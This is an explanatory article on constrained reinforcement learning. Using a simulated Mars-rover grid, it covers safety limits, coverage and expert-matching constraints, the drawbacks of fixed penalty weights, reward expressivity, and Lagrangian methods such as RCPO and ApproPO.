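# Constraints in reinforcement learning: limiting unsafe actions, requiring diverse trajectories and following experts when rewards are sparse

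## What does it mean to state a behaviour as a constraint?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training steers it towards behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. The designer has to express every requirement through this one number, including requirements that are not really about getting more of something, such as that a robot should seldom hit an obstacle or that it should see most of a building before it settles on a route.

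A designer can also express such a wish as a constraint, which is a condition on the agent's behaviour that must hold however much reward the agent could gain by breaking it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) argued that much of what designers want is more naturally stated as constraints. They gave three examples: limiting unsafe actions, making the agent's trajectories more diverse so that it explores, and keeping it close to an expert's trajectories when rewards are sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. Their experiments used a simulated Mars rover on a small grid, which is simple enough to show what each term means.

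### The rover grid

The rover starts in the top-left corner and has to reach a goal in the bottom-right corner without hitting a rock. Its *state* is the cell it occupies, and its *actions* are moves to neighbouring cells. With probability 0.05, the rover slips and takes a random action instead of the one it chose. An episode (one run) ends when the rover reaches the goal, hits a rock or has taken 300 steps. This is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

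A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. Because of the slips, one policy can produce many *trajectories*, each the sequence of states and actions in one run. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted by multiplying the reward at step *i* by γ^*i*, where γ is a number below 1. Miryoosefi and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

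In their grid, every step brings a small negative reward, and the end of an episode brings zero, however it ends. Let *c* be the penalty per step. The grid has 64 cells, so the shortest trip between opposite corners takes 14 moves and incurs a total penalty of roughly 13*c* after discounting. A rover that wanders until the time limit incurs about 95*c*. If there is a rock three moves from the start, a rover that drives straight into it incurs at most 3*c*, so crashing gives the highest return of the three.

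The problem extends beyond rovers. Roy, Girgis and colleagues point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that penalties can lead an agent to end its episode as soon as possible, while bonuses can lead it to delay the end. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor use an earlier version of the grid in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), with a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for crashing. Shorter paths pass more rocks, so the size of the penalty determines how much risk is worth taking, and the right size is hard to find.

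One more definition is needed. The *visitation distribution* of a policy is the share of time, here discounted, that it spends in each state or state-action pair. For a state *s* it is

d(s) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s) + γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + …],

where P(s₁ = s) is the probability of being in *s* after one step, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one when the process runs on indefinitely. The expected return depends on the policy only through these shares. As Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, set out, one multiplies the reward of each state-action pair by its share and adds up the products, and the result is the expected return up to a constant factor. Two policies with the same visitation distribution over state-action pairs therefore earn the same return under every reward of this kind.

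### Measurements, and the three requirements

Miryoosefi and colleagues replace the single reward with a *measurement vector* **z**, a list of numbers recorded at each step. For the rover, one entry holds the usual step reward. A second is 1 at the moment the rover hits a rock and 0 otherwise. When the designer also cares about coverage there are 64 more entries, one per cell, to record where the rover is. The long-term measurement of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of these vectors:

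z̄(π) = E[**z**₀ + γ**z**₁ + γ²**z**₂ + …].

This is the same calculation as for the return, done separately for each entry. A constraint requires z̄(π) to lie in a set of acceptable vectors, called the *target set*. All three motivating examples have this form.

For safety, the rock entry of z̄(π) must be at most 0.2. An episode contains at most one crash, so without discounting this entry would be exactly the probability of crashing. Discounting reduces the weight of early crashes slightly (a crash on the fourteenth step counts as 0.88) and that of late crashes much more. A rover that crashed in every episode, but only after more than 160 steps, would therefore stay within the limit. It would also accumulate about six times the step penalty of the direct route, so it is excluded by a minimum return, which Miryoosefi and colleagues set at −0.17. Both limits are needed, because a rover that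 crashes at once can satisfy the limit on return, and one that circles in a safe corner until time runs out can satisfy the limit on rocks.

The diversity constraint requires the rover's visits to be close to uniform over the rock-free cells in the upper-right triangle of the grid. Miryoosefi and colleagues measure closeness by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between each cell's actual and ideal share of visits, and require it to be at most 0.12. The shares are averages over many episodes, which matters because a single trip between the corners crosses only a fraction of the cells. On this grid, then, the rover covers the cells evenly mostly by taking different routes in different episodes. Even coverage does not require varied routes in general, because an agent with time to sweep the whole grid in one episode could repeat the same sweep every time and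 still cover the cells evenly.

For closeness to an expert, the measurements are *features*, numbers that describe a state. In the highway example of Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they might record whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng call the expected discounted sum of the features the *feature expectations*, μ(π), which is a long-term measurement under another name. They estimate the expert's version, μ_E, by averaging over demonstrations, that is, recorded trajectories of the expert, and look for a policy with

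‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε,

where the bars stand for Euclidean length and ε is a small tolerance. The justification is short. Suppose the expert's true reward, which nobody has written down, is a weighted sum of the features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. A policy that meets the condition then has a return within ε of the expert's under that reward, whatever the weights happen to be. Nobody needs to find them out. The result does depend on the feature list: if the expert cares about something that no feature records, the policy can match every total and still neglect it.

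An agent can stay close to an expert in this sense without retracing the expert's path. Abbeel and Ng note that blindly following a recorded trajectory would fail on a highway, because the traffic is different each time.

### Separate limits and convex target sets

The standard formal setting for constraints is older than any of this work. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, where the controller minimises one cost while the others stay under fixed limits. In the version now usual in reinforcement learning, a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is the problem

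maximise J_r(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for k = 1, …, K,

where J_r is the expected return, each J_k is the expected discounted total of one cost, and d_k is that cost's *threshold*. A policy that meets every constraint is *feasible*. According to Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, this has become the prevalent formalism for safe reinforcement learning. A lower limit fits as well, once the sign of the measurement is flipped.

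In a CMDP, each limit applies to a single total. With two measurements, we can plot every policy as a point, with the first total on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. A limit on the first total removes everything on one side of a vertical line, and a limit on the second removes everything above or below a horizontal line, which leaves a quadrant. A quadrant generalised to any number of dimensions is called an *orthant*, so separate upper or lower limits are called *orthant constraints*. The rover's limits on rocks and on return are of this type.

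Separate limits on the share of time spent in each cell can't exactly express closeness to uniform. If we plot the share in cell A against the share in cell B, the ideal is a single point, and the policies within a given Euclidean distance of it fill a disc. Limits on each share are vertical and horizontal lines, which can only enclose a rectangle. A rectangle drawn around the disc includes policies near its corners, where both shares are far from the ideal, and a rectangle drawn inside the disc excludes some acceptable policies.

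The mismatch between separate limits for each cell and a single distance limit gets worse with more cells. With 25 target cells, the ideal share is 0.04 each. If the distance limit of 0.12 is replaced by separate limits that let each cell deviate by up to 0.12, a rover that divides its time equally among ten cells and never enters the other fifteen meets all of them, since no cell is off by more than 0.06. Its Euclidean distance from uniform is about 0.24, twice the original limit. Meeting all 25 separate limits guarantees a distance of at most 0.12 only if they are tightened to 0.024 or less. But even a limit of 0.024 excludes a rover that spends 12% of its time in the starting cell and divides the rest almost equally among the others, although its distance is only about 0.08.

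Miryoosefi and colleagues therefore allow any *convex* target set, meaning one that contains every weighted average of any two of its points. Discs and quadrants are convex, but a crescent is not. In principle, one can approximate a disc with straight cuts at different angles, each a limit on some weighted combination of the measurements, and so turn the problem back into a CMDP. A close fit takes few cuts in two dimensions but an enormous number in 64.

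Whether linear limits can express a requirement can depend on how one measures distance. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers closeness to an expert's visitation distribution under several distances. Linear limits suffice if distance means the largest deviation in any one entry or the sum of all the deviations, but not if it means Euclidean distance. Some versions of expert-following need even less. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire assume that the designer knows which direction of each feature is good. The natural requirement is then an orthant constraint, which sets a lower limit on each feature at about the expert's level. This also leaves the agent free to outdo the expert, whereas Syed and Schapire observe that matching the expert's totals from both above and below ties the agent to a poor expert's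 mistakes.

Convexity suits these problems because agents can randomise. An agent with a *mixed policy* draws one of several policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The mixed policy's long-term measurement is the average of the individual policies' measurements, weighted by the probability of drawing each. Suppose, leaving discounting aside, that the rover has a short route on which it crashes half the time and a long one on which it crashes one time in twenty. Taking the short route in a third of episodes gives a crash probability of 0.2. If the short route has the better return, this mix gives the highest return possible from the two routes under the limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a CMDP with K constraints has an optimal solution that combines at most K + 1 extreme points of the set of visitation distributions,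 each of which belongs to a deterministic policy.

If the target set is convex, choosing at random among acceptable policies is also acceptable. The framework therefore excludes some sensible requirements. For example, a designer who wants the rover to be predictable might require it to pass a certain rock on the left in nearly all episodes or in nearly none. A policy that nearly always passes on the left and one that nearly never does would each satisfy this requirement, but a coin flip between them would not.

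### Maximising return, or only meeting the limits

A CMDP has an objective as well as constraints, and its solution is the feasible policy that does best on that objective. Miryoosefi and colleagues start from a simpler task, the *feasibility problem*, which is to find any mixed policy whose long-term measurement lies in a given convex target set C. Here, return is just another measurement, and a designer who cares about it sets a level it must reach, such as the rover's −0.17.

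A method for solving feasibility problems can also maximise the return, by binary search. If the return is known to lie between −1 and 0, one first checks whether a return of at least −0.5 is attainable together with the other constraints, then tries −0.25 if it is or −0.75 if it isn't, and continues halving the range. Ten such checks locate the best attainable return to within a thousandth. When the checks are done by a learning algorithm, each answer is only approximate and the checks require extra training, although Miryoosefi and colleagues reuse policies from one check in the next.

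The main difference for the designer is what they must know beforehand. Maximising return doesn't require deciding how much is enough, but the feasibility problem does. If the required level is too high, no solution exists, and if it is too low, a mediocre solution may satisfy it. Miryoosefi and colleagues set the level at −0.17, slightly below the return that Tessler and colleagues' method, which does maximise, had already reached on the same grid.

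### Where the three examples came from

The examples come from separate literatures with quite different motives. Zahavy and colleagues later put all the examples into one form, in which the agent minimises a convex function of its visitation distribution.

Limits on unsafe behaviour come from control engineering, by way of Altman's CMDPs. Geibel, in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, applied reinforcement learning to problems with two criteria and considered two ways of limiting the second. One caps its expected value, and the other caps the probability that a single run exceeds the limit. These differ because the average can be acceptable even when a few runs go very badly. The rover's rock constraint caps an expected value, though for a yes-or-no event like a crash the two types of limit are nearly equivalent.

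The diversity example comes from work on exploration without any reward. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) proposed learning a policy that spreads its visits as evenly as possible across states. They measured evenness by *entropy*, which is largest when every state gets an equal share of visits, and made it the objective to maximise. Miryoosefi and colleagues turned this goal into a constraint so that it could be combined with a safety limit, and on the rover grid they used Euclidean distance instead of entropy. Adamczyk, Kamoski and colleagues (2026) still use the original objective in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, where they compute maximum-entropy policies without repeatedly running the agent to estimate where it goes.

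The idea of staying close to an expert comes from *apprenticeship learning*, which Abbeel and Ng and Syed and Schapire used for tasks whose reward nobody could write down. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but could not specify a reward for driving well. Sparse reward is a different problem, in which the reward is known and correct but the agent almost never encounters it, and so learns little by trial and error. Demonstrations can help in both cases. The rover experiments do not test this third use of constraints, because they constrain rocks, return and coverage but not distance from an expert.

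## Why not write the requirement into the reward?

A designer who already has a reward can add each requirement to it as a penalty. If *r* is the ordinary reward and c₁, …, c_K are the costs recorded at each step, the agent then maximises its expected return under

r − w₁c₁ − … − w_K c_K,

where each *penalty weight* w_k is a fixed number that sets how much its cost subtracts. This takes no new algorithm, because the result is again a single reward. For the rover, the designer would subtract some amount for every crash and leave the rest alone.

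This plan can go wrong in three ways that are easy to confuse. Good weights may take a lot of work to find, they may not exist, or they may exist and still not lead the learner to the right policy. Experiments mainly show how much work the search takes, while whether good weights exist and whether they lead to the right policy are mathematical questions.

### The search for weights

The weight on crashes sets how much extra return the agent needs to justify a crash. If the penalty is 0.1 per crash, the rover should accept one extra crash in every ten episodes whenever that raises its average return, before penalties, by more than 0.01. But the designer has a crash rate in mind, and the rate that a given penalty produces depends on the routes available on the map. Designers therefore usually train the agent, measure its crash rate, change the weight and train again. Roy and colleagues add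 that current learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best policy for a given reward, so when an agent performs poorly, either the weights or the training may be at fault.

To see how the search grows with the number of requirements, they gave an agent a navigation task in a small simulated arena. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each requirement's weight, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale, and trained an agent for three million steps on every combination. One requirement therefore took 7 training runs, two took 49 and three took 343.

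With only the marker requirement, every weight produced an agent that met it, and many of these agents also navigated well. With the marker and lava requirements together, only two of the 49 agents met both and navigated well, one with weights of 0.1 and 2 and the other with weights of 0.25 and 1. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents succeeded.

Part of this decline comes from the choice of requirements. Looking at a marker hardly interferes with reaching a goal, but the lava is in the way, so the search with two weights was harder for a reason unrelated to the number of weights. The grid was also coarse, with seven values per weight spread over a factor of a hundred, and each combination was trained only once. Suitable weights for all three requirements may well exist between the grid points. But the largest search already used about a billion steps of simulated experience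 without producing a usable agent, and doubling the number of values per weight would multiply the number of runs by eight. Constraints do not remove the difficulty either. When Roy and colleagues imposed five requirements as constraints, a standard constrained learner met all five but failed at the navigation task until the researchers modified the method.

A designer with only one weight to set can search much more efficiently. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning should replace fixed penalties with constraints wherever a requirement is non-negotiable. Their examples come from outside reinforcement learning, but the penalties work in the same way. In one, a small neural network that classifies images may keep at most half of its connections. They trained it once with a very small penalty on connections and once with a very large one, then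 repeatedly tried a weight between the two that had come closest to the target from either side. The seventh run kept 50.5% of the connections, which was within their tolerance of one percentage point. Missing the target did little harm here, since all seven networks classified at least 99.96% of the training images correctly. The method works because raising the weight steadily lowers the share of connections. With several weights, changing one also shifts the quantities that the others are supposed to control, so the designer can no longer simply search between two values.

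Another of their experiments shows how narrow the range of useful weights can be. A classifier must sort 400 points into two classes while giving class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. Only half of the points belong to class 0, so meeting this requirement lowers accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues tried a weight of zero and 19 others from 0.0001 to 100. The 14 smallest weights left the average probability between 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to about 75% or higher. A weight of 2.15 came closest to the target and gave an accuracy of 74%.

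They compared this with a Lagrangian method, which raises the weight during training while the requirement is unmet and lowers it when there is slack. This method also has a setting to choose, the size of the adjustments. They tried the same 20 values as adjustment sizes, and 15 of them brought the classifier to 70%, with an accuracy of 84%. In these runs the weight settled at about 1.83, between the neighbouring grid values of 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep may well find a fixed weight that works. So this experiment, like the one in the arena, is evidence about how much searching it takes to find a suitable weight, and it leaves open whether one exists.

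Many practitioners would reply that a little tuning is usually enough. Ramirez and colleagues grant that moderate tuning often gives acceptable results, and the seven-run search for the smaller network supports this for a single requirement. They respond that an acceptable compromise can still break the requirement. That is true of the training objective, but a designer can enforce the limit however the agent learned, by measuring the crash rate after each run and rejecting every agent above the limit. This takes extra training runs, which are manageable for one requirement and a fast simulator but can already be prohibitive for three requirements.

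### Problems in which no weight works

For some problems, the search fails no matter how fine the grid is. Ramirez and colleagues give an example with one variable *x*, an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The task is to make cos *x* as small as possible while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit, say 0.5. As the angle grows, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the best choice is the largest angle the limit permits, which is 30 degrees, where the cosine is about 0.87.

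Now replace the limit with a penalty of weight *c*, and minimise

cos x + c sin x.

At 0 degrees this sum equals 1, and at 90 degrees it equals *c*. Its graph arches upwards in between, so the minimum is always at one of the ends. If *c* is below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, where the sine is 1 and breaks the limit. If *c* is above 1, the minimum is at 0 degrees, where the sine is far below the limit and the cosine is as large as it can be. If *c* equals 1, the two ends tie. No value of *c* puts the minimum at 30 degrees. When *c* is about 0.58, the graph is level at 30 degrees, as one would normally expect at a minimum, but this is the top of the arch, where the sum is largest.

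The reason is easier to see on a plot of the options, with the cosine on the horizontal axis and the sine on the vertical axis. The options form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, and lower values of both quantities are better. All points with the same penalised total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on *c*. Minimising the total means moving this line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching the arc. The last point of contact is at an end of the arc, whatever the slope. If the arc bulged towards the origin instead, every point on it would be the last point of contact for some slope, and the designer could reach any compromise by choosing *c*.

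More generally, Ramirez and colleagues note that fixed weights can recover the constrained solution when the objective and the limited quantities are convex functions, meaning that their graphs never arch upwards. Neural network training is rarely convex, so it has no such guarantee. Nor can a designer easily check whether the trade-off bulges the wrong way near the required level, because that would require finding the best attainable result around that level, which is the constrained problem itself. The example proves that this failure is possible, but doesn't show how often it occurs in practice.

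### Weights that exist but do not settle the policy

Reinforcement learning avoids this failure because an agent can randomise. Suppose the limit on the sine applied to the average over many tries. Choosing 0 degrees half the time and 90 degrees the other half would give an average sine of 0.5 and an average cosine of 0.5, which is much better than the cosine of 0.87 at 30 degrees. Randomising adds the straight line between the two ends of the arc to the available options, and this line lies closer to the origin than the arc does.

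Mixed policies do the same in every constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), so the trade-off between return and costs never bulges the wrong way. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build on a known consequence of this, the absence of a *duality gap*. Suppose that at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare. Then there are weights w₁, …, w_K for which the highest value of

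J_r(π) − w₁(J₁(π) − d₁) − … − w_K(J_K(π) − d_K)

over all policies equals the highest return that any feasible policy can earn. As before, J_r stands for the return, J_k for a cost and d_k for its threshold.

The right weights exist, but the angle problem shows why this may not be enough. When lotteries are allowed, the right weight there is 1, but at that weight both ends and every lottery between them have the same penalised value. The penalised objective therefore does not favour the half-and-half lottery, which meets the limit, over one that breaks it.

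Calvo-Fullana and colleagues construct a three-state decision problem with this property. An agent moves between a base and two regions it must monitor. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay for another step or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and should spend as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. One solution is to flip a fair coin at every step to choose between the two available moves, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each state. No feasible policy spends more time at the base, because the regions require at least two thirds of the time.

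The designer could turn the problem into a single reward by giving the agent 1 for every step at the base and λ for every step in a region. The weight λ acts as a bonus because the requirement is a minimum. Suppose first that λ is below 1. The base gives the highest reward, but the agent cannot stay there, so it returns after every visit to a region. It spends half its time at the base and half in the two regions together, so it cannot spend a third of its time in each region.

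If λ is above 1, a region gives more reward than the base, so the agent stays in the first region it enters for the rest of the run. An agent that chose its region by a coin flip would average half its time in each region over many runs, but one region would still go unwatched in every run, and the agent would spend almost no time at the base.

When λ is exactly 1, every step gives the same reward wherever the agent is, so every policy is optimal, including the coin-flipping policy and one that never visits the second region. Unequal weights don't help, because the agent then neglects the region with the lower reward.

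A weight of 1 is still the right one in the sense of the duality result. Every policy earns 1 per step, and subtracting the weight times the required third for each of the two regions leaves 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which is the largest share of time at the base that the limits allow. The weight therefore gives the value of the best solution, but it does not determine which policy achieves it. A finer grid might help with the 400 points, but it would not help here, because no weight makes the right behaviour the only optimal one. Raising the weight past 1 switches the agent from one wrong behaviour to another.

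Ties like this occur because every ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, while a constrained problem may have only random solutions. In the monitoring problem, a deterministic policy always leaves the base for the same region and never reaches the other, so it cannot satisfy the constraints. At the right weights the random solution is optimal, but some deterministic policy must be optimal too, so the two tie. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread because the solutions to constrained problems are often random policies. If only one policy is optimal at the right weights, however, it also solves the constrained problem, and finding those weights is enough.

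How much a tie matters depends on the policies involved. The rover with two routes met its crash limit of 0.2 by taking the short, dangerous route in a third of its episodes and the long, safe one in the rest. Suppose the short route's return is higher by 0.045. If the penalty for a crash is below 0.1, the rover always takes the short route and crashes in half its episodes; if it is above 0.1, the rover always takes the long route and crashes in one episode in twenty. No penalty makes the mixture the only optimal choice, but the long route also meets the limit, and always taking it lowers the average return by only 0.015, which a designer could easily accept.

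The rover's coverage requirement is more like the monitoring problem. Under any fixed reward for visiting cells, some deterministic policy is optimal, and on this grid such a policy takes nearly the same route in every episode. For even coverage to be optimal as well, many different routes would have to give the same total reward, and varying the route would then give no more reward than repeating one.

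These arguments assume a learner that maximises its reward exactly. Many practical learners, including the one that Roy and colleagues trained, receive an extra bonus for acting unpredictably, so their action probabilities change gradually as the weights change. In the monitoring problem with both weights at 1, the bonus would lead the learner to choose the coin-flipping policy, because it is the most random one. But the learner would choose the same policy if the requirement were 20% of the time in one region and 40% in the other, which that policy would not meet. The designer could probably correct the shares by adjusting the weights, but would have to search for the right values again.

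Giving the agent memory also solves the problem. An agent that repeats the cycle base, region 1, region 1, base, region 2, region 2 spends a third of its time in each place without any randomness. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a kind of memory too, in which the weights keep being adjusted while the agent acts and its actions depend on the current weights.

### What a reward can express

These penalties are all weighted sums of quantities chosen in advance. A designer might instead look for an entirely different reward that produces the desired behaviour. According to Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, such a reward always exists, because "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number.

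Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested a precise version of this idea using *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the current step. In one version of the problem, a task is a set of acceptable deterministic policies. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the highest attainable return and every other deterministic policy earns less. The designer cannot change the environment or its description of the state.

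No Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. On the rover's grid without the rocks and the goal, a reward that expressed this task would have to make both "always left" and "always up" optimal. Because the rover sometimes slips, either policy can eventually take it to any cell, so to be optimal each must choose a best action in every cell. Left and up would then both be best actions everywhere, and a rover that went left in some cells and up in others would earn just as much reward despite breaking the rule.

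Abel and colleagues also define tasks as rankings of policies and as rankings of trajectories. A reward expresses such a task if its returns produce the same ranking. They find that some of these tasks are inexpressible too. To see whether inexpressible tasks are rare, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked each set with an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Random sets of policies are not much like the tasks that designers have in mind, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often the problem would arise in real projects.

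In the example, a small penalty for each change of direction removes the difficulty if the state also records the direction of the previous move. The example therefore supports using a better description of the state at least as much as it supports using constraints.

Constraints have a limited advantage here. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, report a result by Miura, who compared rewards and CMDPs on tasks defined by which policies are acceptable. A CMDP expresses such a task if every acceptable policy meets its limits and every unacceptable one breaks at least one of them. By this standard, CMDPs can express every task that Markov rewards can, and more.

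The reason seems to be geometric. If every policy can reach every state, the visitation distributions of the deterministic policies are the corners of a many-sided solid. The policies that maximise a reward lie where a flat plane touches this solid from outside. The plane may be unable to touch the desired corners without touching others, just as no straight line can touch a square at two opposite corners only. Limits can remove the unwanted corners one at a time. For the four directions, this would keep the four desired policies and exclude every other deterministic policy. But the limits would also admit some random policies that change direction within an episode, because these can have the same visitation distribution as choosing one of the four policies at random for each episode.

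Skalse and Abate set a stricter standard in their main results, where a task is a ranking of all policies and a reward expresses it only if the returns put every policy in the same order. If a task were just a single deterministic policy, they note, it would be trivial to ask whether a reward can express it, because some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. They use the full ranking because a learner seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment. It is likely to end up with a mediocre one, so the reward should rank those correctly too.

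By this standard, a reward can express an objective that combines several returns only if the objective ranks policies by a fixed weighted sum of those returns. Maximising one return subject to a threshold on another does not rank policies this way, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets. In Skalse and Abate's version of the rover example, fewer crashes are always better while the crash rate is above 0.2, whatever happens to the return. Once the rate is at or below 0.2, only the return counts. A weighted sum trades crashes against return at the same rate throughout, so it cannot reproduce this change. It may still rank the right policy first. The result therefore rules out a reward that ranks all policies as the constrained objective does, but a reward could still produce a good agent.

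Rewards that take the agent's whole history into account do not solve this problem. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective. They say that one way can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. One of the 17 scores each complete trajectory, by any rule, and ranks policies by their expected score.

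Even this cannot express the requirement that a certain trajectory occur with probability at least 0.5, with no preference for higher probabilities. A score that makes 0.5 better than 0.4 must favour that trajectory over the alternatives, so it also makes 0.6 better than 0.5. The rover's crash limit has the same form, except that it sets a maximum instead of a minimum. Subramani and colleagues find ways of stating objectives that can express such thresholds, but they suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive ones in general.

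### Whether a limit is a reasonable thing to want

One reply from defenders of the reward hypothesis is that reward is enough for the purposes that matter. According to Subramani and colleagues, Silver and co-authors argued in 2021 that maximising a single reward is enough to drive most behaviour in natural and artificial intelligence, and Vamplew and co-authors answered a year later that developing and aligning general intelligence takes several rewards. Roy and colleagues consider the hypothesis a poor guide to design whether or not it is true. Even if a suitable reward exists, it may not have a simple form, and a designer can't use a reward they can't write down.

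The other reply is that an objective no reward can express may be unreasonable. This reply rests on a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy four conditions of rationality, then the outcomes can be scored so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected score. Several later papers add conditions under which this score takes the form of a Markov reward, although the discount may have to vary from step to step. An objective that no score for trajectories can express must therefore violate at least one of the original four conditions. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether such a violation counts against the objectives or the conditions.

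The crash limit violates the independence condition, which implies that a fault the rover can do nothing about should not affect how it drives. Suppose one policy crashes in 20% of episodes and another never crashes but earns a slightly lower return. If the objective is return and the crash limit is 20%, the riskier policy is better. Now suppose a mechanical fault destroys the rover in half of all episodes, whichever policy it follows. The two policies then crash in 60% and 50% of episodes. Both rates exceed the limit, and the careful policy is now better because it crashes less often.

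This is a serious objection if the designer is willing to trade crashes against progress at some rate, because a penalty can encode that rate. But the reversal makes sense if the limit is a budget. An operator who is allowed to lose only a certain number of rovers has good reason to drive more carefully when faults are already using up the allowance. Someone else may also have set the limit, in which case it need not reflect the designer's preferences.

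Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints improve accountability. Others can check whether an agent meets a stated limit, and relaxing that limit visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as effectively, but it can pass for routine tuning. They acknowledge that one can still measure how an agent trained with penalties behaves, but there is no stated level to compare the measurement with. This is a good reason to publish the limit but a weaker reason to use a constrained learner, since a designer can publish a limit and still tune penalties to meet it.

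Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences with no natural threshold, as well as stand-in measures for which nobody knows what level would be acceptable. For example, a designer may want the rover to use less energy, however little it already uses. A limit of 30 units wouldn't capture this preference, because it would rule out 31 and give the rover no reason to use 20 instead of 30.

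## How can a learner that only maximises reward be made to meet constraints?

Most constrained methods use an ordinary algorithm that maximises a single reward, and repeatedly change that reward. They train the agent, measure how far it is from each limit, adjust the weights in the reward and train again. The designer sets the limits, and the program searches for the weights. Even good weights can leave several policies tied for the highest reward, so these methods also need a way to turn the weights into a policy that meets the limits.

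### Adjusting the penalty during training

The *Lagrangian method* starts from the penalised objective and lets training change the penalty weight, which then goes by the name of *Lagrange multiplier*. With one cost, the problem becomes

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of [J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)],

where λ is the multiplier and J_r, J_c and d are the return, the cost and its threshold, as before. The minimum over λ enforces the limit. If a policy's cost exceeds d, a larger λ pushes the expression down without end, so that policy cannot be the maximiser. If the cost is at or below d, setting λ to zero gives the lowest value, which is the plain return. The formula therefore restates the constrained problem.

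An algorithm usually alternates between two steps. For the current λ, it trains the policy on the combined reward r − λc. The remaining term, λd, is the same for every policy and makes no difference to which one is best. The algorithm then measures the policy's cost and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d)),

where α is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls when there is slack. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, a fixed penalty is the special case in which α is zero. In their two timed experiments, updating the multiplier added about 5% and 2% to the training time.

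Suppose the rover has two routes. The fast one hits a rock with probability 0.4 and has a return of −0.10. The slow one hits a rock with probability 0.05 and has a return of −0.20. The limit on the probability of a hit is 0.2. With a penalty of λ per hit, the fast route is better while λ is below 0.10/0.35, or about 0.29. A learner that always finds the better route begins with the fast one, and each update raises λ by 0.2α. Once λ passes 0.29, the learner switches to the slow route, and each update lowers λ by 0.15α until the learner switches back.

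From then on λ hovers around 0.29. Its rises and falls balance when the learner makes three fast updates for every four slow ones. Averaged over these updates, the hit probability is exactly 0.2 and the return is about −0.157, the best return that any random choice between the two routes can achieve within the limit. But at any one moment the policy is either too risky or more cautious than necessary.

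Tessler and colleagues based reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO) on this scheme. RCPO updates three things at different speeds, rather than finishing the policy's training before each change of λ. The *critic*, a network that predicts the future combined reward from each state, changes fastest. The policy changes more slowly, shifting towards actions that the critic rates highly. λ changes slowest, so that the policy has nearly adapted to the current penalty before the penalty changes again. Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy that meets the limit, provided that a learner trying only to reduce the penalty could never get stuck above the limit. The theorem does not guarantee the best return among policies that meet the limit.

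Tessler and colleagues also tested RCPO on six simulated robots that had to keep their average motor torque below 25%. On HalfCheetah, a fixed weight of 0.00001 gave a torque of 41% and a return of 2,462, while a weight of 0.1 gave 14% and a return of about zero. RCPO reached 27%, slightly over the limit, with a return of 1,547. But they tried only four fixed weights (0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100), so a good one may lie between 0.00001 and 0.1. On Walker2d, the fixed weight of 0.1 did better than RCPO, with less torque and a return of 824 against 592. The results are stronger evidence that an adjustable weight saves searching than that it leads to better policies.

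### ApproPO: constraints as a game

RCPO handles a separate limit on each total. Miryoosefi and colleagues designed *approachability-based policy optimization* (ApproPO) to handle any convex target set, including the disc-like sets that express even coverage. ApproPO minimises the Euclidean distance between the long-term measurement z̄(μ) of a mixed policy μ and the target set C. The policy is feasible when this distance is zero.

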